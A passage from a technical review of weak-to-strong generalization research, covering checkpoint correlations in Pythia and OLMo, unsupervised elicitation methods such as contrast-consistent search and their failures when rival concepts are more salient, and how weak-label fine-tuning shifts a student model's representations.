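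In this report's terms, ρ is closer to prominence than to accessibility, because the student starts from the strongest direction whatever that direction represents. A perfectly readable target at right angles to the strongest direction would have an alignment of zero. There is some evidence that real concepts are also readable but poorly aligned with the strongest directions. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) fitted sentiment probes to Pythia checkpoints, giving each probe only the directions along which the vectors varied most. With about 100 labelled examples, the probes did best when they could use many directions, which the paper links to weak alignment between sentiment and the strongest directions.

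### Simulations

Yao and colleagues simulated this process with a supervisor whose product with the target was 0.5. When they trained students for 30 steps, only those whose alignment was above a threshold beat the supervisor. In runs of 2,000 steps, a student that started with an alignment of 0.1 never beat the supervisor, while students that started at 0.7 or 0.9 easily did.

The last two results are unsurprising, since both students were closer to the target than their supervisor before seeing any weak labels. In a more informative simulation, the student had an alignment of 0.4 and started out worse than its supervisor, but it still finished better when the learning rate was between 0.0001 and 0.001. At a learning rate of about 0.01 or more, every student failed, including those that started out very well.

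Students trained for too long drifted back towards the supervisor's error. This must eventually happen in a model where the student can copy the supervisor exactly, so the gains depend on stopping early as well as pretraining.

In other theories, a student can outperform its supervisor without pretraining. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the supervisor and student are identical linear models, and both train to convergence. The student can still do better if it trains on enough weak labels to learn the signal but too few to reproduce the supervisor's noise. Yao and colleagues, who claim that pretraining is necessary, accept that such cases exist and limit their claim to large language models.

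### Hundreds of checkpoints

For the main experiment, Yao and colleagues used all 154 public checkpoints of the open model Pythia-6.9B and 317 checkpoints of another open model, OLMo-7B, although the sampling rule they describe for OLMo would give about 272. The supervisors were one-billion-parameter models such as Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B. The two preference datasets were HH-RLHF, from which they took single-turn conversations about helpfulness, and CAI-Harmless, which concerns harmlessness. They split each dataset into three sets of 4,000 comparisons, for correct labels, weak labels and testing. Each student trained on its weak labels once, and the results are averages over five random seeds.

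Accuracy was poor at the earliest checkpoints, then rose, then fluctuated around a plateau. For Pythia, students from about the first 15 checkpoints essentially failed to beat their supervisor.

Yao and colleagues also probed every layer at the last token, training on 80% of the examples and testing on the rest. They mainly report the final layer, although earlier work found that probes are rarely most accurate there. The table shows how closely student accuracy followed final-layer probe accuracy and the model's ordinary evaluation loss over the first 50 checkpoints.

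| Student and dataset | R², probe | R², loss | Rank correlation, probe | Rank correlation, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, CAI-Harmless | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.76 | −0.62 |
| Pythia, HH-RLHF | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| OLMo, CAI-Harmless | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.39 | −0.47 |
| OLMo, HH-RLHF | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.66 | −0.49 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy predicts weak-to-strong performance substantially better than loss does. This holds for Pythia, but the OLMo results are mixed. Loss was the marginally better predictor on HH-RLHF by R², and the better one on CAI-Harmless by rank correlation. R² may also understate how well loss predicts performance, because it measures how well a straight line fits. Loss falls steeply at the very start of pretraining, when accuracy has hardly moved, so even a close relationship between the two would be curved.

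### How much of the correlation is a shared trend?

Pythia's developers saved the starting weights, ten checkpoints from the first 512 training steps, and then one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. The first 50 checkpoints therefore include 11 barely trained models. Any two measures that start near chance and improve with training will be correlated across these 50 checkpoints.

Suppose that the probe and the student both average 52% accuracy on 15 early checkpoints and 62% on 35 later ones, and that within each group their accuracies vary independently with a standard deviation of one point. Probe accuracy would then not help predict which of two later checkpoints makes the better student. Yet over all 50 checkpoints, R² would be about 0.91 and the rank correlation about 0.63. None of the measured R² values is higher than in this example, and only the rank correlation for Pythia on CAI-Harmless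 is clearly higher.

The real curves rise more gradually than in this example, so the probe may still have further predictive value. A correlation among the later checkpoints, where both measures fluctuate without a trend, would be better evidence of this. Yao and colleagues had 104 more Pythia checkpoints but report correlations only for the first 50. The p-values, as low as about 10⁻²⁵, don't strengthen the evidence, because their calculation assumes that neighbouring checkpoints are independent.

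There may be little left to predict on the plateau, at least for HH-RLHF, where probes in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* were already close to the limit set by human disagreement. This limit may also help explain why R² was lower on HH-RLHF than on CAI-Harmless for both models.

It is also unclear whether the students were trained in full or only through a linear head. The main text describes a linear head on a frozen model, but the appendix describes fine-tuning with a learning rate of 0.00001, which would be typical for training all of a model's weights. If the model was frozen, the student and the probe were both linear readouts of the same model, one fitted to weak labels and the other to correct ones, so their accuracies should rise together. The probe's accuracy would in effect be a strong ceiling, and the correlation would show only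 that students with higher ceilings tend to score higher. If all the weights were trained, the correlation is more informative, because fine-tuning could have built features that the probe did not find.

The study measured the student's accuracy instead of PGR. Because the supervisor was fixed, accuracy tracks the student's gain in points. It may not track the share of the gap recovered, because the student's accuracy when trained on correct labels can rise too. The early failures are also less meaningful with a fixed supervisor, since a seven-billion-parameter model trained for a few hundred steps would, despite its size, probably do worse than its supervisor even with correct labels.

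### Readable before the model can express it

A probe could predict the early results better than loss does for a reason unrelated to weak supervision. Loss depends on the model's output layer, which turns the last vector into a score for every possible next token. A reward-model student replaces this layer, so the original layer's quality hardly affects the student's performance.

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the output layer can lag behind the rest of the model. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 gives "is" a higher score than "are". But when the researchers passed the same step-1,000 vector through the finished model's output layer, "are" scored higher. In both Pythia-1B and Pythia-6.9B, linear probes could tell whether the subject was singular or plural before the output layer reflected it. To check that the probes were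 not just picking up surface clues, they compared them with probes on the untrained model and on the prompt's tokens alone.

They then pretrained small models with 31 million parameters, changing only how fast the output layer learned. When it learned faster, the gap closed sooner and the final loss changed little. A model's outputs early in training are therefore an unreliable guide to what its representations contain, and the performance of a student with a new output layer should depend more on the representations than on those outputs.

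Concepts also become readable at different times. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* found that the concepts in two moral tasks became readable about 4,000 training steps apart under the same probing method. The later task used examples in which the moral difference depended on how words combined. At a checkpoint between these two points, one concept would be readable in the model and the other would not. Comparing how well that model learned the two concepts from weak labels would remove the shared trend, which comparisons across checkpoints cannot fully remove.

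### Models with the same loss

Another way to remove the trend is to compare models trained for the same length of time. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers that differed only in their starting weights and the order of their data. The training text stated geometric facts about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, but never gave their coordinates. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to compute angles between pairs of cities. In each fine-tuning pair, both cities were in the Americas or both were in the rest of the world, while the test pairs combined the two groups.

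The final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but test accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 models exceeded 30%. The 27 models with the lowest loss included two of these 15, about as many as expected by chance. The top tenth of models by score on a linear probe, fitted before fine-tuning, included seven. The probe was therefore much better than loss at finding good models, though it still missed more than half.

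Yang and Park also changed the representations directly, rather than only studying correlations. They trained two poor models on ordinary pretraining text while pulling their layer-5 activations towards those of one of the best models, and kept up this pull during fine-tuning. Accuracy on the test rose to 28% and 27%. When they instead trained the poor models to match the good model's next-word predictions, accuracy stayed at about 7%. They found a similar improvement in real language models. Copying representations between versions of Pythia-160M raised accuracy on questions that combine two facts from 25.6% to 40.3%.

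This is strong evidence that representations affect what a model learns from fine-tuning, even when pretraining loss is almost the same. The models had to extend a pattern to new combinations of cities, but all the labels were correct, so it remains untested whether a good representation would also have protected them from a supervisor's mistakes.

### A test across many concepts

Two preference datasets cannot show whether a student gains more on concepts that are more salient to it. To test this directly, researchers would measure the salience of many concepts in one student before any fine-tuning, train the student on weak labels for each concept, and check whether the more salient concepts led to larger gains. No published study appears to have done this.

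Mehri and Schütze came closest in October 2026 with their 70 kinds of fact, because they compared concepts within one model and so avoided the shared trend. Their probe could use only the 16 directions along which a model's vectors varied most, so it measured a mixture of accessibility and prominence. The probe also helped to predict individual mistakes. When a fine-tuned model gave the wrong animal for a place, they translated the animal back into the answer it stood for. That answer was among the probe's top three for 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% when they shuffled the wrong answers among the places. It was among the pretrained model's own top three for 11.5% of the errors, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

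Their experiment would need only one more step to test weak supervision. A small model could learn the animal labels for some places and then label other places, making some mistakes, and a larger model could learn from those labels.

The supervisors would have to be equally accurate on every concept, or the quality of the labels could explain the differences in gain. One could train each supervisor on more or fewer examples until it reached, say, 70% accuracy. But equal accuracy is not enough. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves this for students that fit a linear function with squared error. In one example, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other, depending on whether the supervisors' largest errors lie in directions that the student can represent. In a simulation with structured errors,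 the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was only 0.34.

The test would therefore need two versions for each concept, one with 30% of the correct labels flipped at random and one with labels from a small model that is 70% accurate. If salience predicted gains only with random flips, it would measure resistance to noise and be much less useful for real supervisors. The researchers could also fit a probe to the student's representations to measure how easily it can detect which of the supervisor's labels are wrong.

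Measuring salience properly would take more than one probe score per concept. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) is a partial example of how to do this. It ran 12 probing tasks at every layer and checkpoint, each with a control task and three random seeds. Few-label curves would be a useful addition for studying weak supervision.

The analysis would also have to control for the strong ceiling, because concepts with high probe accuracy usually have high ceilings, which leave more room for gains. Salience would be a useful measure if, among concepts with similar ceilings, the more salient ones still gained more. The number of weak labels matters too, since *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* shows that the range in which a student improves can depend on the noise and the structure of the data. The researchers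 should try several amounts, since 4,000 labels could be too many for some concepts and too few for others.

Such a test would need many concepts. With 22 concepts, the number of language benchmarks that Burns and colleagues used, a measured correlation of 0.5 between salience and gain would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.10 to 0.76. With 70 concepts, the interval would be about 0.30 to 0.66.

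## When another concept is more salient than the target, 2023 to 2026

A linear probe can show that a model represents a concept, but it needs labels that specify the concept. A method without labels finds whichever concept is easiest to find in the model's representations. Researchers developed such methods to get true answers from models on questions that people can't check, an aim known as unsupervised elicitation. The methods often find a concept other than truth, and these failures are useful evidence of which concepts are most salient to the model.

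### Looking for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search, or CCS. It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", so that exactly one version is true. It records the model's activations for both versions. It then subtracts the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector, and does the same for "No", so that a probe can't simply detect the last word. Finally, it trains a linear probe to output p⁺ and p⁻, the probabilities that the "Yes" and "No" versions are true, by minimizing

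(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 every time.

A simpler method subtracts the "No" vector from the "Yes" vector for each question and finds the top principal component of these differences, which is the direction along which they vary most. It then answers each question according to which side of zero its difference falls on along that direction. Neither method determines which side means "true", so researchers usually pick the side that agrees better with the correct labels.

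Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate, the top component 70.1%, and prompting the models 67.2%. CCS sometimes worked with a single pair of statements. Burns and colleagues concluded that truth is often salient in language models. But a probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%, so the models represented a good deal of information about truth that neither method found.

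### Inserted words and a character's opinions

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no property of the questions, not only truth, satisfies the CCS loss perfectly. Let h be 1 for questions that have some property and 0 for the rest. If a probe outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, its probabilities add up to one and the smaller of the two is always zero, so the loss is zero. The property that CCS finds therefore depends on the activations and the probe's starting weights. The proof does not guarantee that a linear probe can express every such property, so experiments are needed to show what CCS finds in practice.

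The main experiments used film reviews and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Each review came in two versions, one calling it positive and one calling it negative. The unsupervised methods classified the reviews' sentiment well. Farquhar and colleagues then ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random for each review. The top component now separated the two words and classified sentiment no better than chance. In many of the 50 runs of CCS, which differed only in their starting weights, the probe identified the inserted word perfectly.

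This is surprising because both versions of a review ended with the same word, so its effect should mostly cancel when one vector is subtracted from the other. Presumably the model also represents combinations of the inserted word and the answer, and these combinations differ between the versions.

A more realistic test added a character called Alice, described as an expert everyone agrees with, and gave her a random opinion of each review. The methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes might only have detected whether two mentions of "positive" or "negative" matched. In another test, the prompt described Alice as always giving the wrong topic for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answers about companies, while classifying other topics well. The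 top component mostly predicted the correct topic.

The competing concept was not always more prominent than the target. When the task was to choose a text's topic, the correct choice was more prominent in Chinchilla than the inserted word, and the top component matched the correct choice. Competing concepts also had less effect in a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, where the methods followed Alice's opinion only after she had stated it several times. Prominence therefore depends on the task and on later training as well as on pretraining.

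### Labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, proposed a method that uses the model's predictions instead of its activations. Internal coherence maximization starts with about eight randomly labelled examples. It then repeatedly

1. picks an example and shows the model the other labelled examples in a prompt;
2. gives the example the label that the model finds most likely;
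3. fixes contradictions, such as two different answers to one maths question both labelled correct; and
4. keeps the change if it raises the score U = αP − I.

P is the sum of each label's log probability given all the other labels, I is the number of contradictions, and α sets the balance between them. P is high when all the labels seem to follow one rule the model recognizes. The penalty for contradictions discourages giving every example the same label. To avoid getting stuck, the method sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, but it does this less often as the search goes on.

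The table compares models trained or prompted with these labels, models given correct or human labels, and CCS probes. The mathematics task used Llama 3.1 8B, and the other tasks used Llama 3.1 70B.

| Task | Coherence labels | Correct or human labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a maths solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Is an answer true or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
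| Which chat response is better? | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) | 53.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | – |

These scores are less remarkable than they look. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* that much simpler methods closed most of the gap to the performance reached with correct labels. On the chat responses, a prompt with one randomly labelled example scored within a point of prompts with correct labels. They also found that the contradiction check for the misconceptions task may leak correct labels, because it uses them to decide which answers must share a label. When they ran the published code on the chat data, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%.

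OpenAI suggested in 2023 that base models may not saliently represent which response people prefer. But on chat responses, a random label works almost as well as correct ones for Llama 3.1 70B, so the model evidently needs little more than the task description. The results may differ because newer pretraining text contains more chat conversations, or because OpenAI's comparisons were harder.

Wen and colleagues also trained reward models based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using 5,000 comparisons. Here, human labels gave better results on average than coherence labels. On two difficult test sets, the model trained on human labels scored 66%, while most of the others were near chance.

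Coherence labels also worked better in prompts than correct labels randomly corrupted to the same accuracy, although earlier comparisons had found systematic errors more harmful than random ones. This may be because coherence labels contain mistakes the model would make anyway, so they don't teach it new ones.

### The sun-poem test

To show where their method fails, Wen and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write pairs of poems in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun, and defined that poem as the better one. The task description asked only which poem was better, and the method's accuracy with Llama 70B was no better than chance.

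The model can almost certainly detect the word "sun", although Wen and colleagues say that the concept is not salient. But nothing in the task connects the sun with quality. If every label followed the sun rule, the model could probably predict each label from the others, so the labels might score well. Labels that followed rhyme or tone might score just as well. No method could discover the preference for poems that mention the sun from the poems alone.

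### Rivals in mathematics, politics and online comments

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of methods against more natural competing concepts, using Llama 3.1 8B. The first dataset paired each maths question with one correct and one incorrect solution, one of which, chosen at random, had a feature unrelated to its correctness.

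| Added feature | How it appeared | Effect on most methods' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The prompt said that a professor had given the same answer | Fell by more than 10 points |
| Punctuation | Extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Stayed within 5 points |
| Tense | Past or future tense instead of present | Stayed within 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement did the most damage because it is the most salient of the three. They did not measure salience separately, so the experiment cannot show that salience predicts the damage. A professor's answer is also usually good evidence, so the model may have changed its estimate of which solution was correct. In that case, the methods would have found what the model represented as true.

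The other two datasets already contained rivals. One consisted of political statements with separate labels for factual correctness and political leaning, which were uncorrelated. The other consisted of comments on news sites, labelled for toxicity and sexual explicitness. The prompt specified which property to judge. When it asked for leaning or toxicity, the methods did well. When it asked for factual correctness or sexual explicitness, most of them still followed the other property:

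| Method | Source of guidance | Asked for correctness, followed | Asked for explicitness, followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | None | Leaning | Toxicity |
| Top principal component | None | Leaning | Toxicity |
| Repeated prompting | The model's earlier answers, used as examples | Leaning | Explicitness |
| Easy-label probe | Correct labels for number comparisons | Leaning | Toxicity |
| CCS plus easy labels | Both losses together | Leaning | Toxicity |
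| Ensemble of random probes | Agreement among probes, or easy labels | Leaning | Toxicity |
| Ensemble of principal components | Agreement among components, or easy labels | Correctness | Toxicity |

In the last column, "toxicity" includes cases where a method matched both properties about equally well. An eight-billion-parameter model may also be unable to classify many political statements as true or false, which would make methods more likely to match political leaning than truth.

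The ensembles combined 128 or 256 probes or components, in the hope that at least one would detect the target. One version reversed any probe that disagreed with the ensemble on most examples, which can't help if most probes detect the rival. The other version gave more weight to probes that did well on number comparisons such as those of Marks and Tegmark. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on these would get about 55 times the weight of a probe at chance. But if the other 127 probes in an ensemble of 128 were at chance, it would have only about 30% of the total weight.

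Two attempts to reduce the effect of the professor's opinion did not help. Scaling the probes in an ensemble to have equal influence lowered the ensemble's accuracy. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) had noted that after CCS removes the difference between "Yes" and "No", the next most salient feature may not be knowledge. It proposed normalizing clusters of similar pairs separately, but this gave no appreciable improvement in tests by Canavan and colleagues.

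Easy labels were more useful for detecting malicious computer commands when at least 99% of the training examples were safe. A probe trained only on number comparisons reached an AUROC of 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B, while no other method exceeded 0.75. With the 8B model, the probe reached only 0.67. The imbalance did not affect the probe because it was not trained on the commands. The other methods did poorly even with balanced data. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) attribute this partly to salient features such as length in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*.

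A rival concept can also come from how researchers assemble a dataset. When Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions, CCS learned to tell maths from politics. Repeated prompting ended up marking all the liberal opinions as correct.

### Which failures weak labels could repair

An unsupervised method can miss the target concept because the model lacks it, has it but doesn't connect it with the task, or represents another concept more prominently. Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong training, so the effect of weak labels in each case has to be inferred.

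If the model lacks the concept, even a probe trained on correct labels will do badly on new examples. Weak labels would have to teach the concept from scratch, and the model would learn their errors too, so better pretraining is a more promising remedy. Burns and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model can judge a statement but does not do so as it reads. In that case, changing the prompt may be enough. When questions invited common misconceptions, telling Chinchilla to interpret them literally made the top component more accurate.

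Weak labels should help most when the model has the concept but doesn't connect it with the task. In the poem test, the model only needs to learn which property the labels follow, and even labels with many random errors would match the sun more often than they would match an unrelated property.

When another concept is more salient than the target, the outcome of training depends on what kind of errors the supervisor makes, as it did with word overlap. On the maths solutions, labels with random errors would still match the truth more often than they matched the professor's opinion. But if the supervisor made its errors by following the professor, training on its labels could make the professor's opinion even more salient.

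A high probe score for the target rules out the first of these failures but not the last. Suppose that, in a representation of the maths solutions, the coordinate for truth is +1 or −1 and an independent coordinate for the professor's opinion is +b or −b. The difference between the "Yes" and "No" versions then has a variance of 4 along the truth coordinate and 4b² along the opinion coordinate. If b is 0.9, the top component gives the correct answer every time. If b is 1.1, it matches the professor's opinion and is right only half the time. A probe trained on correct labels scores 100% in both cases, because it learns from those labels to ignore the opinion coordinate.

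Farquhar and colleagues report a possible real example. On a topic-classification task with the 11-billion-parameter T5 model, their unsupervised methods scored near chance, although a supervised probe could solve the task. But they measured the probe on its own training examples, so some of its accuracy may have come from memorization.

Detecting a rival concept that is more salient than the target requires comparing concepts. Relative extractability compares them directly, but only if researchers have already named and labelled the rival. An unsupervised method can reveal a rival that nobody had thought of, although contrast pairs will hide many of them. For example, word overlap between a question and its proposed answer is the same whether the prompt ends in "Yes" or "No", so most of it cancels when one prompt's representation is subtracted from the other's. It doesn't cancel when a student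 is trained on single examples, so truth could be more salient than word overlap in the contrast pairs but less salient in ordinary training.

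## How training on weak labels changes the student's representations, 2026

Training on weak labels changes a student's representations as well as its answers. In OpenAI's experiments, it raised linear-probe accuracy from 72% to 78%, so it seemed to make the target concept easier to read from those representations. A paper from May 2026 proved that weak-to-strong training can leave a student's other features intact. Another from the same month, by Le and colleagues, measured how far students drift from their pretrained representations and how much this drift might explain their poor transfer to new data.

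### How fine-tuning can spoil good features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) explained in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* how fine-tuning can do harm even when every label is correct. Suppose, for example, that the correct answer is x₁ + x₂, and the pretrained model has a single feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂. At the start, b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the feature matches the correct answer exactly. The output is v times the feature, where v is the head and starts at zero. In the training data, x₂ is always zero.

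Training a linear probe changes only v, which rises to 1 and makes the output correct for every input. Fine-tuning also changes b₁, but b₂ stays the same because the training data contain no information about it. With small steps, training ends at b₁ ≈ 1.27 and v ≈ 0.79. Their product is 1, so the model fits the training data perfectly, but its response to x₂ is 21% too small. Fine-tuning can therefore make a concept more salient on the kind of input the model trained on while making the model worse at using it on other inputs.

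Kumar and colleagues proved that, in linear networks of this type, a fine-tuned model with a random or zero starting head has some error outside the training directions throughout training, so early stopping doesn't remove it. As a remedy, they fit a linear probe first and used it as the starting head for fine-tuning. In the example, v would then start at 1, and no error would be left to push b₁ away from its original value. Howard and Ruder had taken a similar precaution in 2018, when they unfroze a network's layers one at a time from the top.

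The accuracies below are averages over six image datasets and ten shifted test sets. In one of these tests, models trained on sketches had to classify photographs, clip art and paintings.

| Method | Test data like the training data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Probe first, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Probing's advantage over fine-tuning depended on good pretrained features and a large shift. With a weaker pretrained model, fine-tuning beat probing on shifted data in the one case tested (71% against 66%). The measured features fit the theory only loosely. On a dataset of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of shifted images almost as far as those of familiar ones (0.0167 against 0.0188). In the example, the unseen direction doesn't move at all. Fitting the head before fine-tuning reduced both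 movements about twentyfold.

Nobody appears to have tested this two-step method with weak labels. As with the reverse order that Burns and colleagues suggested, the student could learn to copy the supervisor's mistakes. Its answers would then repeat those mistakes even though the method had protected its features.

Reward models usually start with a random head, so the same problem could affect them. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) addressed it by keeping the model's original word-predicting head and training both heads on the same activations, so the activations had to stay useful for generating text.

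### Weak preferences that don't transfer

The penalty that Le and colleagues proposed, called Anchor, keeps the student's activations close to those of a frozen copy of the original model. For a pair of responses a and b, the loss is

loss = L_weak + λ(Dₐ + D_b), where D = (1/Td) Σₜ ‖hₜ − hₜ⁰‖²

L_weak is the usual loss, which penalizes the student for departing from the supervisor's preference probability. The vectors hₜ and hₜ⁰ are the last-layer activations of the student and the frozen copy at token t of a response. T is the number of tokens in the response, and d is the dimension of the vectors. λ sets how strongly training keeps the student's activations close to the frozen copy's.

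The experiments used three datasets about helpfulness (HelpSteer3, Anthropic Helpful and UltraFeedback) and three about harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). Supervisor models with one to two billion parameters labelled data for student models with eight billion. The table shows the Llama models' accuracy after training on HelpSteer3 alone.

| Model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
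|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Student, no penalty | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Student, λ = 0.01 | 76.6% | 58.2% | 70.2% |
| Student, λ = 0.001 | 76.7% | 60.1% | 70.6% |
| Student, λ = 0.0001 | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| Strong model, correct HelpSteer3 labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |

The weakest penalty worked best. It was also best or tied for best in at least five of six further comparisons with Qwen models. The only weaker setting tested was no penalty at all, so the ideal value could be even lower.

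Le and colleagues measured drift by comparing the trained and original models with CKA, which checks whether two models treat the same pairs of inputs as similar, and with a related measure. The drift was concentrated in the middle and final layers. Anchoring generally reduced it, and λ = 0.01 kept the student closest to the original. The student with λ = 0.0001 drifted further but was more accurate, which suggests that some drift is useful.

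Drift can be measured without labels. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, ranked 48 fine-tuning runs of an image model by their CKA similarity to the original model. This ranking correlated at 0.96 with how much accuracy the model kept on a different task. The correlation doesn't show that one causes the other, because the runs differed in learning rate, which affects both drift and forgetting. The runs also used correct labels rather than weak ones.

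Weak labels caused only a small part of the transfer problem that Le and colleagues found. On a new dataset, students trained without the anchoring penalty scored an average of 6.37 points below a strong model trained on that dataset's own correct labels. A strong model trained on correct labels from the original dataset also fell short, by 5.22 points, so weak labels accounted for 1.15 points of the gap. Anchoring cut this to 0.23, an average benefit of 0.92 points, much smaller than it appears in the table. In seven of the 24 tests on new data, the anchored student did worse than the ordinary one.

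The hardest case for Anchor was Qwen's transfer from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful. The anchored student scored 56.8%, while its supervisor and the ordinary student both scored 59.4%. A strong model trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels scored only 58.4%, so better labels would not have solved the problem. The datasets differ in many ways, including the average length of preferred responses, which is 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. Le and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown drift to be the only cause of poor transfer.

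Other ways of limiting the student's training also helped in the Llama experiment. Early stopping raised accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 54.4% to 56.8%, and a penalty on changes to the weights raised it to 57.1%. The weight penalty did better than Anchor on UltraFeedback (72.9% against 71.8%). However, moving the trained weights halfway back to their original values sharply reduced accuracy on HelpSteer3, to about 57%. Perhaps the reward head had adapted to the changed activations and no longer worked on activations closer to the originals, as Kumar's theory would suggest.

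### A theory in which other features survive

Awano and Suzuki, in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, model the student as a two-layer network. Its input x is a list of d numbers representing a prompt and a response. The true reward is a sum over several tasks, and each task k depends on x only through one direction, θₖ. Pretraining has given the student the s-dimensional subspace that contains each direction, but not the direction itself. The student has a separate group of neurons for each task.

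Training has to turn the target task's neurons towards the target direction, θ. With s = 128, a neuron pointing in a random direction within the right subspace has an alignment with θ of about 1/√128, or 0.09. Ordinary training gives a very weak signal at this alignment because, as in the theory of Yao and colleagues, the reward has no overall linear or quadratic trend along θ. If the lowest-order trend is fourth order, the pull on a neuron with alignment z is proportional to z³.

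Awano and Suzuki strengthen the signal by changing the weak labels. They clip the supervisor's output r to a small range and train on r·exp(r), which is roughly r + r². The squared term has a quadratic trend even though r has none. The pull is then proportional to z, so alignment grows by a constant factor per step:

zₜ₊₁ ≈ (1 + ηc)zₜ

Here η is the step size and c is a constant. At an alignment of 0.09, z is 128 times as large as z³. The number of steps needed grows roughly as s^(3/2) and doesn't depend on d, apart from logarithmic factors.

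The preservation theorem gives two conditions under which neurons for other tasks keep most of their alignment with their own directions until training stops. Those neurons must overlap little with the target's subspace, and the other tasks must have more neurons than the target or a smaller weight in the reward, so that each of their neurons receives a smaller push.

For comparison, Awano and Suzuki analyse supervised fine-tuning on correct labels without the transformation, using inputs spread over all d dimensions. If another task's direction is correlated with the target's, that task's neurons start out more closely aligned with the target. With a correlation of 0.3, their initial alignment is 0.3 instead of 0.09, which makes the cube of the alignment, z³, about 40 times as large. They can therefore turn towards the target before the target's own neurons do, and the student then loses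 the other task's feature, which they used to represent.

A simulation with d = 1,024, s = 128 and two tasks correlated at 0.3 behaved as predicted. It used 64 neurons for the target task and 512 for the other task. After 10,000 steps of weak-to-strong training, the target neurons that met the theorem's starting conditions had reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the target direction, while the other task's neurons stayed at about 1.0 with their own direction. After 20 million steps of supervised fine-tuning, the target neurons still had not converged, and neurons from the other task had reached an alignment of about 0.8 with the target direction.

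### Why the two results can both be true

The theory compares training on weak labels with training on correct labels, but the two procedures also use different inputs and transform the labels differently, and the proof relies on these other differences. The theory also requires the weak supervisor to be nearly perfect, with errors no larger than about 1/√s, or 0.09 in the simulation. This excludes a supervisor that follows word overlap on many examples. The theorem does not show that the student outperforms its supervisor on the target task. Awano and Suzuki consider the student stronger because it learns the target while keeping abilities that the specialized supervisor lacks.

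In the theory, the student also trains on inputs from its own distribution, almost all of them in the target's subspace. Le and colleagues used fixed datasets and the supervisor's untransformed probabilities, so the theorem doesn't cover their students. Some evidence from language models trained without a weak supervisor suggests that the source of the inputs matters. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with online reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on text it has just written. On unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs, the representations of models trained by reinforcement learning kept a similarity of 0.94 to the original model's, while supervised fine-tuning changed the representations more.

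The two papers also mean different things by preservation. Awano and Suzuki ask whether a student that learns one task keeps its features for other tasks, while Le and colleagues ask whether a preference learned on one dataset works on another dataset about the same kind of preference. A student could keep all its features and still fail Le and colleagues' test if its head relied on features that predict helpfulness only in HelpSteer3. Awano and Suzuki's theory doesn't cover this failure because it doesn't analyse training of the second layer, which turns the features into a reward. They point out that training this layer in the usual way would push the other tasks' weights to zero, since the supervisor's labels contain no information about those tasks.

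The amount of training matters in both papers. The preservation theorem holds only up to the point where training stops, and early stopping helped the Llama student. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) includes a simulation in which a student became almost perfect on test data, then got worse as it kept fitting its supervisor's labels.

The theory also implies a trade-off for generative fine-tuning. According to Awano and Suzuki, training on task text could concentrate the student's inputs on the target's subspace, which would let the student find the target more precisely. But the training could also pull the neurons for other tasks towards that subspace, where weak-label training would affect them more.

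### Probes before and after training

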